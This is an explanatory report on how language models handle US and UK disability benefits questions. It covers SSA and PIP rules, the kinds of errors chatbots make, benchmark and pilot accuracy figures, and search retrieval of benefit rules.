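# Language models for legal and disability benefits paperwork: accuracy, errors and checking

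## How disability benefits are claimed and where language models are used

Disability benefits are government payments to people whose illness or impairment limits what they can earn or how they manage daily life. Claiming them is largely paperwork. The claimant (the applicant) fills in forms, gathers medical evidence, reads a decision letter and, if refused, argues in writing that the decision was wrong. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, claimants and their advisers have used language models for parts of this work. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text that write an answer by predicting likely next words.

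In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two federal disability programmes that use the same medical test for adults. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays people who have a sufficient work record. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) requires no work record and pays people with very low incomes and few assets who are older or disabled, including disabled children. SSDI served about 7.3 million people in 2024 and SSI about 7.5 million, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). The nearest British equivalent, Personal Independence Payment (PIP), instead pays people who have difficulty with listed everyday activities, whether or not they have a job.

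### A claim for SSDI or SSI

A hypothetical claimant, a 52-year-old warehouse packer in Ohio with osteoarthritis in both hands, stopped work in March 2026. Her application must cover her conditions, treatment and past jobs. An SSA field office reviews it and sends it to the state's disability determination service, where an examiner makes the first decision. SSA receives about 2.2 million such claims a year. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that the wait for a first decision grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024.

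Most of the reading at this stage is of medical records. One person's records can exceed 1,000 pages, around 80 percent of them unstructured, and by one study's estimate, half the evidence repeated reports from earlier visits. Other claimants have hardly any records, because they lack insurance or have been homeless. A language model looks useful for condensing long files and for helping people describe limits that no doctor wrote down. Some state examiners use an SSA program named IMAGEN to organise the medical file and bring key evidence to the top.

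The examiner then applies the five-step test described in the Social Security Administration's *Sequential Evaluation of Title II and Title XVI Adult Disability Claims* (2024), a section of the public manual that SSA staff work from. Title II covers SSDI, and Title XVI covers SSI. The examiner takes the steps in order and stops as soon as one settles the claim.

1. Is the claimant engaging in "substantial gainful activity", meaning work above a set level of earnings? If so, she is not disabled. The packer earns nothing, so her claim goes on.
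2. Does she have a severe impairment that a doctor can establish medically, and that has lasted or should last at least 12 months, or should end in death? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does the impairment meet or equal an entry in SSA's Listing of Impairments? If it does, she is disabled and the test is over. If it does not, the examiner assesses her "residual functional capacity", which is what she can still do despite her condition.
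4. Can she still do any of her past relevant work, either as she actually did it or as employers across the country generally have it done? A yes to either question defeats the claim.
5. Can she adjust to any other work, given that capacity, her age, her education and her experience? If not, she is disabled.

The outline is simple, and most chatbots could probably recite it. Nearly all the difficulty is in the terms, which are defined elsewhere. That section of the manual refers the reader to at least nineteen others, and it has exceptions. An examiner may sometimes take step five before step four, the earnings question does not apply when the Social Security Administration (SSA) reassesses a young person at 18, and children claiming SSI face a different test. Step three is also easy to misread. SSA slides describe the listings as a way to screen people in, and nobody loses a claim merely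 by failing to match one, but a claimant who learns that her condition is "not in the listings" may take that as a refusal.

Suppose the packer also answered telephones in an insurance office until 2013. The Social Security Administration (SSA) used to consider the past fifteen years of work, so an examiner who thought she could still answer telephones would have refused her claim at step four. In April 2024, SSA published a rule, due to start on 8 June, that cut the period to five years and excluded any job that started and stopped within 30 calendar days. Three days before that date, *Intermediate Improvement to the Disability Adjudication Process* (2024) deferred the change, which took effect on 22 June (Social Security Administration, 2024). A person or program relying on the April text would give the wrong starting date, while one relying on an older text would wrongly tell the packer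 that she could be refused because of a job she left thirteen years ago.

A more recent change affects step five. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 SSA reorganised its instruction on people who can manage less than the full range of sedentary work. The examiner must judge whether their limits slightly or significantly "erode the occupational base", meaning the jobs still open to someone with that capacity. This judgement could well decide the case of a claimant with painful hands. An older ruling, SSR 96-9p, also remains in force, so an adviser has to read both.

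Some benefit rules use figures that change every January. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) Fact Sheet* reports that the monthly earnings limit at step one rose from $1,620 to $1,690, and to $2,830 for blind people. The higher limit applies to Social Security benefits but not to SSI, according to the agency's *Automatic Determinations*. The limit on what a single SSI recipient may own stayed at $2,000. The agency's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026) reports further adjustments, so an answer about amounts that is correct in December can be wrong in January.

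The Social Security Administration (SSA) sends its decision by letter. Fewer than half of applicants succeed, according to *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* by Savin, Freitag and Borus, a study of access to disability benefits in 2025. A claimant who disagrees with the decision has 60 days from receiving it to ask for a reconsideration (SSA, *Request reconsideration*). If she appeals a medical refusal on paper, SSA asks for three forms: the request itself, an updated disability report and an authorisation to release records. The request form has a small blank space for her reasons (SSA, *Request for Reconsideration*), and the agency's handbook advises claimants to be specific (SSA, *Filing a “Request for Reconsideration”*). To give specific reasons, she has to understand why the examiner refused her claim and at which step.

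When the Social Security Administration (SSA) finds that someone receiving benefits is no longer disabled, that person must appeal within 10 days of getting the letter to keep receiving payments during the appeal, according to an SSA leaflet. If the person asks a chatbot how long they have to appeal, "60 days" is a correct answer, but following it could cost them months of income.

The state service that refused the claim also handles the reconsideration. After a second refusal, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then for review by SSA's Appeals Council, and finally go to federal court. The outcome depends partly on the state and the judge, and claimants can't learn from the written rules which judge they will get. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes significant variation between state services, and for many years individual judges allowed anywhere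 from 10 to 90 percent of claims. SSA has since narrowed that range, but differences remain.

### A claim for PIP

If the packer lived in Leeds, she would claim PIP from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). In Glasgow, she would claim Adult Disability Payment, which replaces PIP in Scotland and has its own review procedure. The PIP form asks how her condition affects twelve activities, ten of daily living and two of mobility. The Social Security (Personal Independence Payment) Regulations 2013 give each activity a set of descriptors, which are short statements of difficulty that carry points. Eight points across the daily living activities earn the standard rate of that part of the benefit, and twelve earn the enhanced rate. Mobility is scored separately, with the same thresholds.

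For preparing food, a claimant who needs an aid or appliance scores two points, one who needs supervision or assistance scores four, and one who cannot prepare and cook food at all scores eight. Ordinary words again have special meanings. A "simple meal" is a cooked one-course meal for one from fresh ingredients, so a claimant who can heat a ready meal may still score points. "Cook" means to heat food at or above waist height, so the assessment ignores whether a claimant can bend down to an oven. Under other parts of the regulations, a person counts as able to do an activity only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time, and a descriptor must normally apply on more than half of days.

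A health professional usually assesses the claimant, and the decision letter then gives a score for each activity. The claimant has one month to ask DWP to look at the decision again, which is called a mandatory reconsideration. If that fails, the claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal. As in Ohio, a useful letter explains how particular facts meet a particular descriptor.

In 2024, a caseworker in Middlesbrough described an informal trial of ChatGPT in davidsmithp1000's thread *AI* on rightsnet, a forum for UK welfare advisers. Asked what to put in a PIP reconsideration letter, ChatGPT produced ten points and the correct one-month limit. The caseworker found little to add, but would have asked for the assessment report before sending the letter, rather than in the letter itself as ChatGPT had suggested. The caseworker then asked for a paragraph about preparing food with osteoarthritis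 in the hands. The result described pain when gripping utensils and chopping ingredients, and the caseworker judged it too generic, though stronger than some claimants' own attempts. It leaves out whether the person uses an aid, needs someone's help or struggles on most days, which are the facts that earn points under the PIP descriptors. The caseworker had supplied only a diagnosis and an activity, so ChatGPT had to guess the symptoms from what is usual for someone with that condition. The trial covered only a couple of questions from one adviser, and today's models are much more capable than the chatbot used.

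### What a language model does, and why fluent text can be false

A language model processes text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of an existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next piece more likely. After very many adjustments, it can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully. When a claimant types a question, the model calculates which pieces are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

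That basic procedure doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true. "The monthly limit is $1,620" and "The monthly limit is $1,690" are equally good English, but the first was true in 2025 and is now out of date. If a model's training text contains many pages with the old figure and few with the new one, the model may well be more likely to produce the old one. Models can confuse rules with similar names in the same way. On rightsnet, a welfare rights officer in Stockport described a colleague who asked Google about the two-child limit, a restriction that then applied to certain means-tested benefits. Google's AI summary said it applied to Child Benefit, a common myth that appears in plenty of text.

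A hallucination is a false statement or nonexistent source that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they have the same grammar and confident tone as true statements. Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents first and has the model answer from the passages found. This helps with outdated figures, provided the search finds the right page.

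### The tools and the people who use them

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are open to anyone. They answer from what the model learned in training, often supplemented by a web search. They can discuss claims in both the US and the UK, but may answer about the wrong country or benefit if the user doesn't name them. Legal research products from publishers such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters draw on collections of statutes and judgments. Their subscribers are mainly lawyers, so a claimant without a representative is unlikely to have access.

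Governments have begun to offer their own assistants. The UK government launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers from its published guidance, in May 2026. The US followed on 29 September 2026 with America.gov, a chatbot for federal information and services. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on its first day the chatbot used official assessments to answer a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and that a day later it declined to answer the same question. It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. The question was about politics, not benefits, but it shows that an official assistant's answers can change overnight with no public explanation. A claimant who relied on an earlier answer may have trouble showing later what it was without a dated copy.

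Tools for advisers put a trained person between the model and the claimant. Local Citizens Advice offices in north-west England tried out Caddy, the best-known British example, with the government as a "co-pilot" for advisers. It drew its answers from GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's public guidance. According to rightsnet's administrator, advisers who saw it presented in 2024 wanted it to cover the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) welfare rights handbook as well. On the same thread, a member of Age UK's staff described testing a chatbot that relied on the charity's own information, and said one response was basically wrong and the others were of a pretty good standard. A welfare rights adviser at Southwark Law Centre objected that even a chatbot that got the law right would need a human able to understand its response. An adviser can spot an answer that belongs to the wrong benefit, which a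 claimant reading alone often cannot do. As the tools improve, this objection becomes more important relative to plain error.

At CPAG's June 2026 webinar, *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*, the charity's AI coordinator, Frances Liddell, cited reports that AI use in the sector had doubled in a year. Baljit Badesha, who directs the London agency Nucleus Legal Advice, said some clients now arrive with long ChatGPT-written emails full of complicated questions, or with their minds made up. He gave the example of a client set on a debt relief order, a form of insolvency that can put a tenancy at risk. The adviser has to restart the interview and ask about housing, because the client had researched only one of several interacting problems.

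### Trust in chatbots and the loss of human help

How common this is among the public is harder to say. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which 70.8 percent at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information about public services and 69.0 percent did so for legal matters. Only 23.5 percent trusted it fully on public services, and 18.7 percent on legal matters. On both topics, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. The odds of trusting chatbots on legal matters were about 4.5 times as high among weekly users as among other people, although the survey cannot show whether using chatbots leads people to trust them or the reverse. Those odds were also about 13 percent higher for each additional decade of age.

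These figures measure trust by topic. The survey did not cover how many people had put a legal or benefits question to a chatbot. Each respondent rated only two of six topics, so each percentage is based on about a third of the sample. The sample also leans towards people who are comfortable online, which means the trust figures may be too high. In the survey, 92.7 percent had used a chatbot at least once, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, cited by Enock and Margetts, in which 35 percent used one weekly.

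People can end up using a source they trust only somewhat when they can't reach a better one, and there is evidence of that kind of shortage in the United States. Savin and colleagues interviewed 52 attorneys and other benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025, after SSA's largest-ever staffing cut. The agency had halved its headquarters staff, merged ten regional offices into four and expanded automated telephone services. The specialists described callers who got stuck in loops, and errors that nobody at the agency seemed able to correct. Some said local offices were making up their own rules, which is a problem for any tool that bases its answers on the published rules.

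SSA, by contrast, cites shorter waits on its national number and a smaller backlog. Both accounts may be accurate. Waiting times can fall because callers give up, so Savin and colleagues want SSA to publish the share of abandoned calls beside them. A backlog also shrinks when an agency refuses more claims at the first stage, as they report SSA was doing. Their interviews with advocates cannot establish how often something happens, and every claimant discussed had a representative, so people without one may well fare worse. The interviews also don't show how many claimants turned to a chatbot because they could not reach a person, though it would be surprising if few had. In the specialists' experience, the changes fell hardest on people with little internet access, unstable housing, or psychiatric or cognitive disabilities. The British survey probably included few such people, since 89 percent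 of its respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good.

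## What counts as an accurate answer about benefits

Suppose the packer in Ohio asks a chatbot how much she can earn in a month and still pass step one of the disability test. The right figure depends on the year and on whether she is blind. If she lived in Leeds and asked about PIP, no figure would be right, because PIP has no earnings limit.

An answer about benefits is accurate if it is true for the person who asked, under the rules that apply where they live and on the date that matters, and if it includes whatever they need to act on it safely. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes separate scores for factual accuracy, meaning that every fact agrees with GOV.UK, and factual completeness, meaning that the response includes all necessary details. It also describes a score for groundedness, which is whether the response keeps to the pages that the search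 retrieved. A response could do well on all three and still mislead someone to whom the pages don't apply.

### Six ways an answer can fail

An answer is false if it misstates the rule. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on Guardian's Allowance, a UK payment to people bringing up a child whose parents have died. The model's output included the false statement that a carer qualifies only as the guardian of a child who has died, an error most readers would notice. It also included the false statement that a carer who gets other benefits for the child cannot claim. This error is much easier to believe, and a grandmother already receiving Child Benefit might well give up on claiming because of it.

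An incomplete answer contains nothing untrue but leaves out a condition or an exception. When Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free. It did not mention that a landlord must choose between that allowance and deducting actual expenses. An answer is also incomplete if it gives the 60-day appeal deadline but omits the 10-day deadline for keeping payments. Retrieval can cause such omissions when the search finds the general rule but misses the exception.

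Some answers are out of date. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes officials at the UK's Department for Business and Trade who described a Google search for the cost of setting up a small charity. Google's AI overview gave £40 by post or £13 online. The officials point out that incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026. The lower figures appear to be old prices. Answers about benefit figures that change each January are prone to the same error.

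Some answers are wrong because they apply to a different place from the one the user asked about. According to the Open Data Institute, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrongly told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland. A user's question may not show whether they live in Scotland or England.

An answer can also rest on an assumption that nobody checked. Qwen3-32B advised a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. Better guidance pages would not have prevented this error, because the missing information was about the user. In long conversations, assumptions can also carry over from earlier questions. GOV.UK Chat uses earlier messages to interpret new questions, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that clearing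 their chats before changing subject will make the answers more accurate. An adviser who asks about several clients in one chat could get an answer about one client that assumes another's age or income.

An answer may be correct but buried in other text. The Open Data Institute warns that very wordy models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be accurate and still overwhelm people with unrelated information. A claimant with pain, fatigue or poor concentration may not read far enough to find a 10-day deadline in the ninth paragraph.

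An adviser with a current handbook can catch a false rule or an outdated figure fairly quickly, but an unchecked assumption is harder to catch that way because the rule in the answer matches the handbook.

### A pension of £33,000 and the winter fuel payment

The winter fuel payment helps older people in the UK with heating costs, and those with higher incomes have to pay it back through the tax system. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give it back. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

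The charge depends on whether total taxable income is above £35,000, but the chatbot had only the pension figure, £33,000. Its answer is right if the person has no other income, but wrong if they also earn £2,500 from a part-time job, which brings their total to £35,500.

The chatbot also suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold, and it linked to the correct guidance. LITRG worries that people will read only the first line. Reading on may not help much either, because the user already believes their income is £33,000, which is under the £35,000 threshold. Unless the caveat explains that wages, rent and other taxable income count too, the user will just check the same £33,000 again.

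A safer answer would put the condition first, for example "not if your pension is your only taxable income", or ask about other income before answering. GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions when a question is ambiguous, but this one is not. To know that it should ask about other income, the chatbot has to detect that the rule depends on total taxable income and that the user has given one part of it.

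*GOV.UK Chat launches* (Government Digital Service, 2026) also says that the tool does not attempt to give advice. This limit is reasonable for a program that explains published guidance. But a plain "no" to a question about one person's money applies the benefit rules to that person, and most people would probably take it as advice.

In some designs, the language model does not make the final decision. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for staff at behavioural health organisations in the United States, in which GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and total savings and passes them to fixed formulas that assess eligibility. A formula that requires total income makes it clear that somebody must supply the total, but it would not prevent an error if the model entered £33,000.

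### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

A few examples cannot show how common these failures are. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure accuracy across the whole of GOV.UK. They copied the text of 2,781 pages and gave it to Qwen 2.5 72B, another Alibaba model. For each page, the model generated fictional people of various ages, incomes, levels of education and UK nations, wrote questions they might ask, and answered them using only that page. The researchers steered the model towards the style of real forum posts, mainly from Reddit. After cleaning, they had 22,066 question-and-answer pairs in 16 subject areas, including benefits.

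A language model wrote both the questions and the answer key. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice, and the researchers adjusted their instructions as a result. Some oddities remain, such as a published pair in which an employer aged under 18 cannot afford an employee's tax refund. The reference answer is hard to understand because it says the money normally arrives within three weeks but can take up to 10 days if the employer gives bank details.

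To score an answer, the researchers first used a small classifier to set aside refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, then broke the rest into single claims and judged whether the reference answer supported each one. If the reference contains K facts, and the tested model makes N claims of which S have support, then:

- precision = S ÷ N
- recall = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1
- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

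If a reference answer has 10 facts and a response makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall reaches its maximum of 1, and the score is about 0.86. A true claim from another GOV.UK page counts against the model if the reference answer doesn't contain it, so this score does not mean that 86 percent of the response is true.

The formula is also weak at detecting incomplete answers. It counts supported claims, so a response that states one fact in two ways gets credit twice and can reach full recall without mentioning the condition that decides the person's case.

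Majithia and colleagues tested eleven models on one public portion of the set, using all 7,355 questions for seven of the models and only 500 for the four ChatGPT models. The table also gives results from a second round, in which each model was first given three sample questions with answers. "Extra claims" is how many more claims a model's answer contained, on average, than there were facts in the reference answer.

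| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Extra claims | Mean score after three samples | Extra claims after three samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.86 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.86 | 7.3 |
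| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.0 | 0.78 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 11.8 | 0.75 | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 0.80 | 7.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 8.5 | 0.80 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 7.5 |

The models' average scores are fairly close, but the spread within each model is more worrying. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or better. Its mean was 0.81, so the lower half must have averaged between about 0.62 and 0.66, and the large standard deviation suggests that some answers scored close to zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku's typical answer was slightly worse, but it gave fewer very bad ones, which may suit a claimant better. The models also rarely declined to answer, and in the first round none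 did so on more than 1.4 percent of questions.

Claude 4.5 Haiku's lead deserves some caution. It made nearly 17 more claims than the reference answer had facts, yet its mean score of 0.87 implies that, on average, at least 77 percent of its claims were judged to be supported. The judge evidently accepted many claims based on a few facts. The longest responses contained repetition, which this scoring does not penalise, and the 8-billion-parameter judge may have been lenient. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, so it also scored its own answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

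The Open Data Institute showed models three sample answers, which it described as forcing them to be concise, and reported that this made them less accurate. Six models then made fewer claims, and five scored lower. Scores fell by only about 0.01 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and by between 0.04 and 0.05 for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B. The sixth model, ChatGPT 5.2, gave shorter answers and scored slightly higher.

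The institute attributes the lower precision of shorter answers to models not putting GOV.UK's information first when they condense. That may be right, but precision could also fall because the model cuts repetition. If a response makes 20 claims and 16 are supported, its precision is 0.80. If the model then drops five claims that only repeated supported facts, 11 of the remaining 15 are supported and precision falls to 0.73, although the reader has lost no information. The result is therefore weak evidence that asking a chatbot for a short answer makes it less truthful.

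### Newer models and newer tests

All eleven models in the benchmark are older than the current ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer generations than ChatGPT 5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and ChatGPT 4o, 4.1 and o3 were already old when the benchmark appeared. The errors about Guardian's Allowance and Sure Start came from small open models that few claimants are likely to use directly. The benchmark probably understates how accurate today's best chatbots are. Its reference answers are also going out of date, as Majithia and colleagues expected, so a model that correctly gives a new benefit rate would lose marks.

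Stronger models appear to apply fixed rules well. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models decided whether people met the Life in the UK and English language requirements for British citizenship. Every frontier model tested on these requirements got every case right. GPT-5-nano, a cheaper model, scored 48.8 percent on the language requirement, which people can meet by several routes. The same company may offer both kinds of model, so its name is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy. Most claimants' questions are also broader than whether someone is eligible, and a chatbot that Nava tested for US benefits caseworkers scored lower on open questions than on multiple choice.

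Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers open questions and more recent chatbots. The British fact-checking charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included asylum support and voter ID, and people marked the answers. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, but some presented old information as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots newer than the models in CitizenQuery-UK therefore still make both errors.

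In a handful of cases, a chatbot also gave different answers to the same question at different times. Benchmark testers and claimants cannot detect this if they ask each question only once. Full Fact's test had only 22 questions, so it is better evidence that these errors still happen than of how often they do.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

The Government Digital Service has a large number of questions from the public, which the benchmarks lack. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app. Demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The app version ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to *DSIT*, the Government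 Digital Service's public record of how the tool works.

The chatbot's accuracy across all topics rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent in the latest, which the Government Digital Service credits to its data scientists and to better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Answers rated inaccurate often addressed only part of the question. Some of these may be intentional, since the chatbot gives a partial answer when it cannot find a complete one on GOV.UK. This suggests that the 10 percent rated inaccurate in the latest benchmark includes many answers that are incomplete rather than false.

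The chatbot now answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. The developers added clarifying questions after noticing that some people got no answer because of their phrasing. If the 90 percent accuracy figure covers only the questions the chatbot answers, then of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or partial one, and 12 get none. For a claimant, no answer is usually better than a wrong one, as long as the chatbot refers them elsewhere.

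LITRG's own test of common tax questions suggested accuracy below 90 percent, though LITRG gave no figure. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors could still make a return necessary. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said that no capital gains tax would arise. Such a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so the giver could owe tax.

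The two results are compatible. LITRG acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax, where answers often depend on details the user hasn't given. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot does not draw on the tax authority's internal manuals, which may limit it on finer points. The 90 percent figure comes from the organisation that built the chatbot and is an average over every topic on GOV.UK. Accuracy on PIP or means-tested benefits could well be lower than that average, because the answers usually vary from person to person, whereas the answer to a question about renewing a driving licence is much the same for most people.

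It is also unclear how the official assessors would have marked the answer about the £33,000 pension. The answer agreed with GOV.UK on the facts it had, included a caveat and linked to the right page. An assessor who compared it with the guidance might have passed it, but one who considered a pensioner with a part-time job would not have.

### Answers that change with the speaker

An accurate chatbot should give the same answer about eligibility to two people who have the same circumstances, live in the same place and ask on the same day. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether models do this. The study used 100 questions about 50 US government benefits, with one question per benefit where the correct answer was "yes" and one where it was "no". Each question supplied the facts needed to decide eligibility, and gender was not one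 of them.

The researchers placed each question at the end of a real conversation between a person and a chatbot. They had 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people whose gender, age, ethnicity and other characteristics were recorded. They then measured how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer "yes" or "no". The question stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the earlier conversation.

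Both models were less likely to say "eligible" to women and non-binary people than to men. The average effect seems to have been small. The plotted differences are at most about 0.05 in log odds, which would lower a 50 percent chance of "eligible" to about 49 percent. That would rarely change the answer in a clear case but could in a borderline one. A shift in the same direction across very many users would still be unfair, even if no single user could notice it.

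Kearney and colleagues measured consistency, not correctness, so a model that wrongly refused everybody would have scored perfectly. They also did not separate how people wrote from what they said about themselves, and some may have stated their gender or circumstances. Both models are now old, and it is unclear whether current chatbots behave the same way. In the meantime, a claimant who has been chatting about other things has a second reason to start a new conversation before asking about eligibility.

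### Five answers in a row

A claim usually depends on several questions. The packer might ask which benefit to claim, whether a few hours of work would matter, what evidence to send, how long she has to appeal and whether a payment to her husband affects hers. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. At 76 percent accuracy, the figure from the earliest GOV.UK Chat benchmark, it would be 25 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all five are right, each answer would need about a 98 percent chance of being right.

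Multiplying 90 percent accuracy across five answers gives a 59 percent chance that all five are right, but this assumes that errors are independent. A chatbot that takes a claimant in Glasgow to be in England may get several answers wrong for the same reason, while someone with one pension, no savings and a permanent address may get five right answers. When errors cluster like this, more than 59 percent of people get all five answers right. At the extreme, 90 percent would get five right answers and the other 10 percent would get five wrong ones. The share could also fall below 59 percent, to a minimum of 50, if errors tended to fall on different people, but that seems unlikely.

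The objection is sound, but it offers little reassurance to people with unusual cases. Imagine that 80 percent of claimants have straightforward cases, where each answer is 98 percent reliable, and 20 percent have unusual ones, where each answer is 58 percent reliable. Overall accuracy is still 90 percent. About 74 percent of all claimants would get five right answers, well above the 59 percent expected if every answer were 90 percent reliable. But only about 7 percent of claimants with unusual cases would get all five right.

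## Finding the right rule

People with unusual cases often need a rule that appears in few of the texts a model learned from. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply the rule by searching for it, but the answer then depends on the search as well as the model.

### From a manual to an answer

In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) built a fairly typical five-step RAG system for US unemployment insurance, which each state runs under its own laws.

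1. The software splits the documents into passages. Hariri and Ho set a length of 1,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and an overlap of 200 tokens so that a cut was less likely to separate a condition from its rule. No passage ran across two sections of a code.
2. It indexes the passages. For a word-based search, it records which words each passage contains. For a learned-vector search, a model turns each passage into a vector, a long row of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
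3. It matches the question against the index. BM25, the standard word-based method, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more points, and repeated words and long passages earn less. A learned-vector search measures how close the two rows of numbers are, so "food stamps" can match "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program" without a word in common.
4. It ranks the passages by score and keeps the top few. Hariri and Ho kept five, then swapped each for the full section it came from.
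5. It puts those sections and the question in front of the model, which writes the answer.

With models from 2024, retrieval raised average accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 54 to 66 percent.

Recall@k measures the search separately from the model. It is the share of questions for which the correct passage is among the first k results. When a question needs several passages, researchers usually count the share of those passages that appear in the first k results.

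Suppose a man learns that SSA no longer considers him disabled, and he asks a chatbot how long he has to appeal. He needs one passage on the 60-day deadline to appeal and another on the 10-day deadline for keeping his payments. If the search ranks them second and seventh and keeps only the top five, recall@5 for his question is one half. The model receives the 60-day rule but no sign of a second deadline. It might still give the 10-day deadline from its training, without help from the search. Keeping ten passages would have included the second deadline but added more irrelevant text.

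High recall doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In 30 outputs that Hariri and Ho checked by hand, the search put the right section in the top five 93 percent of the time, but the models picked it as their source only 73 percent of the time.

### Everyday words and agency words

Agencies write rules in their own vocabulary, which most claimants don't use. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, measured how much this affects search. Sapru's benchmark has 51 passages, each stating one US federal benefit rule, on subjects that include SNAP (food stamps), Medicaid, SSI, SSDI, housing and tax credits. Sapru wrote 25 information needs and phrased each one twice, first in an agency's words and then in everyday words. Both phrasings have the same correct passage, so any difference in the results comes from the wording. The register gap is the fall in search success when everyday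 words replace the agency's.

Sapru tried three search methods: BM25, an older word-based method called TF-IDF, and a "term graph" that links each word to the passages it appears in and the words it appears with. The table gives the percentage of needs for which a correct passage was among the first one, three or five results.

| Search method | Phrasing | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
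| BM25 | Agency | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| BM25 | Everyday | 16 | 32 | 44 |
| BM25 with word list | Everyday | 64 | 76 | 80 |
| TF-IDF | Agency | 88 | 96 | 100 |
| TF-IDF | Everyday | 24 | 32 | 44 |
| Term graph | Agency | 72 | 88 | 96 |
| Term graph | Everyday | 12 | 20 | 36 |

BM25 found all 25 rules when the question used agency words and only 11 when it used everyday words. The 14 it missed included the rules on whether a college student can get food assistance and whether low earners get money back at tax time. On average, 63% of the meaningful words in an agency-worded question also appeared in the correct passage, compared with 11% for an everyday version.

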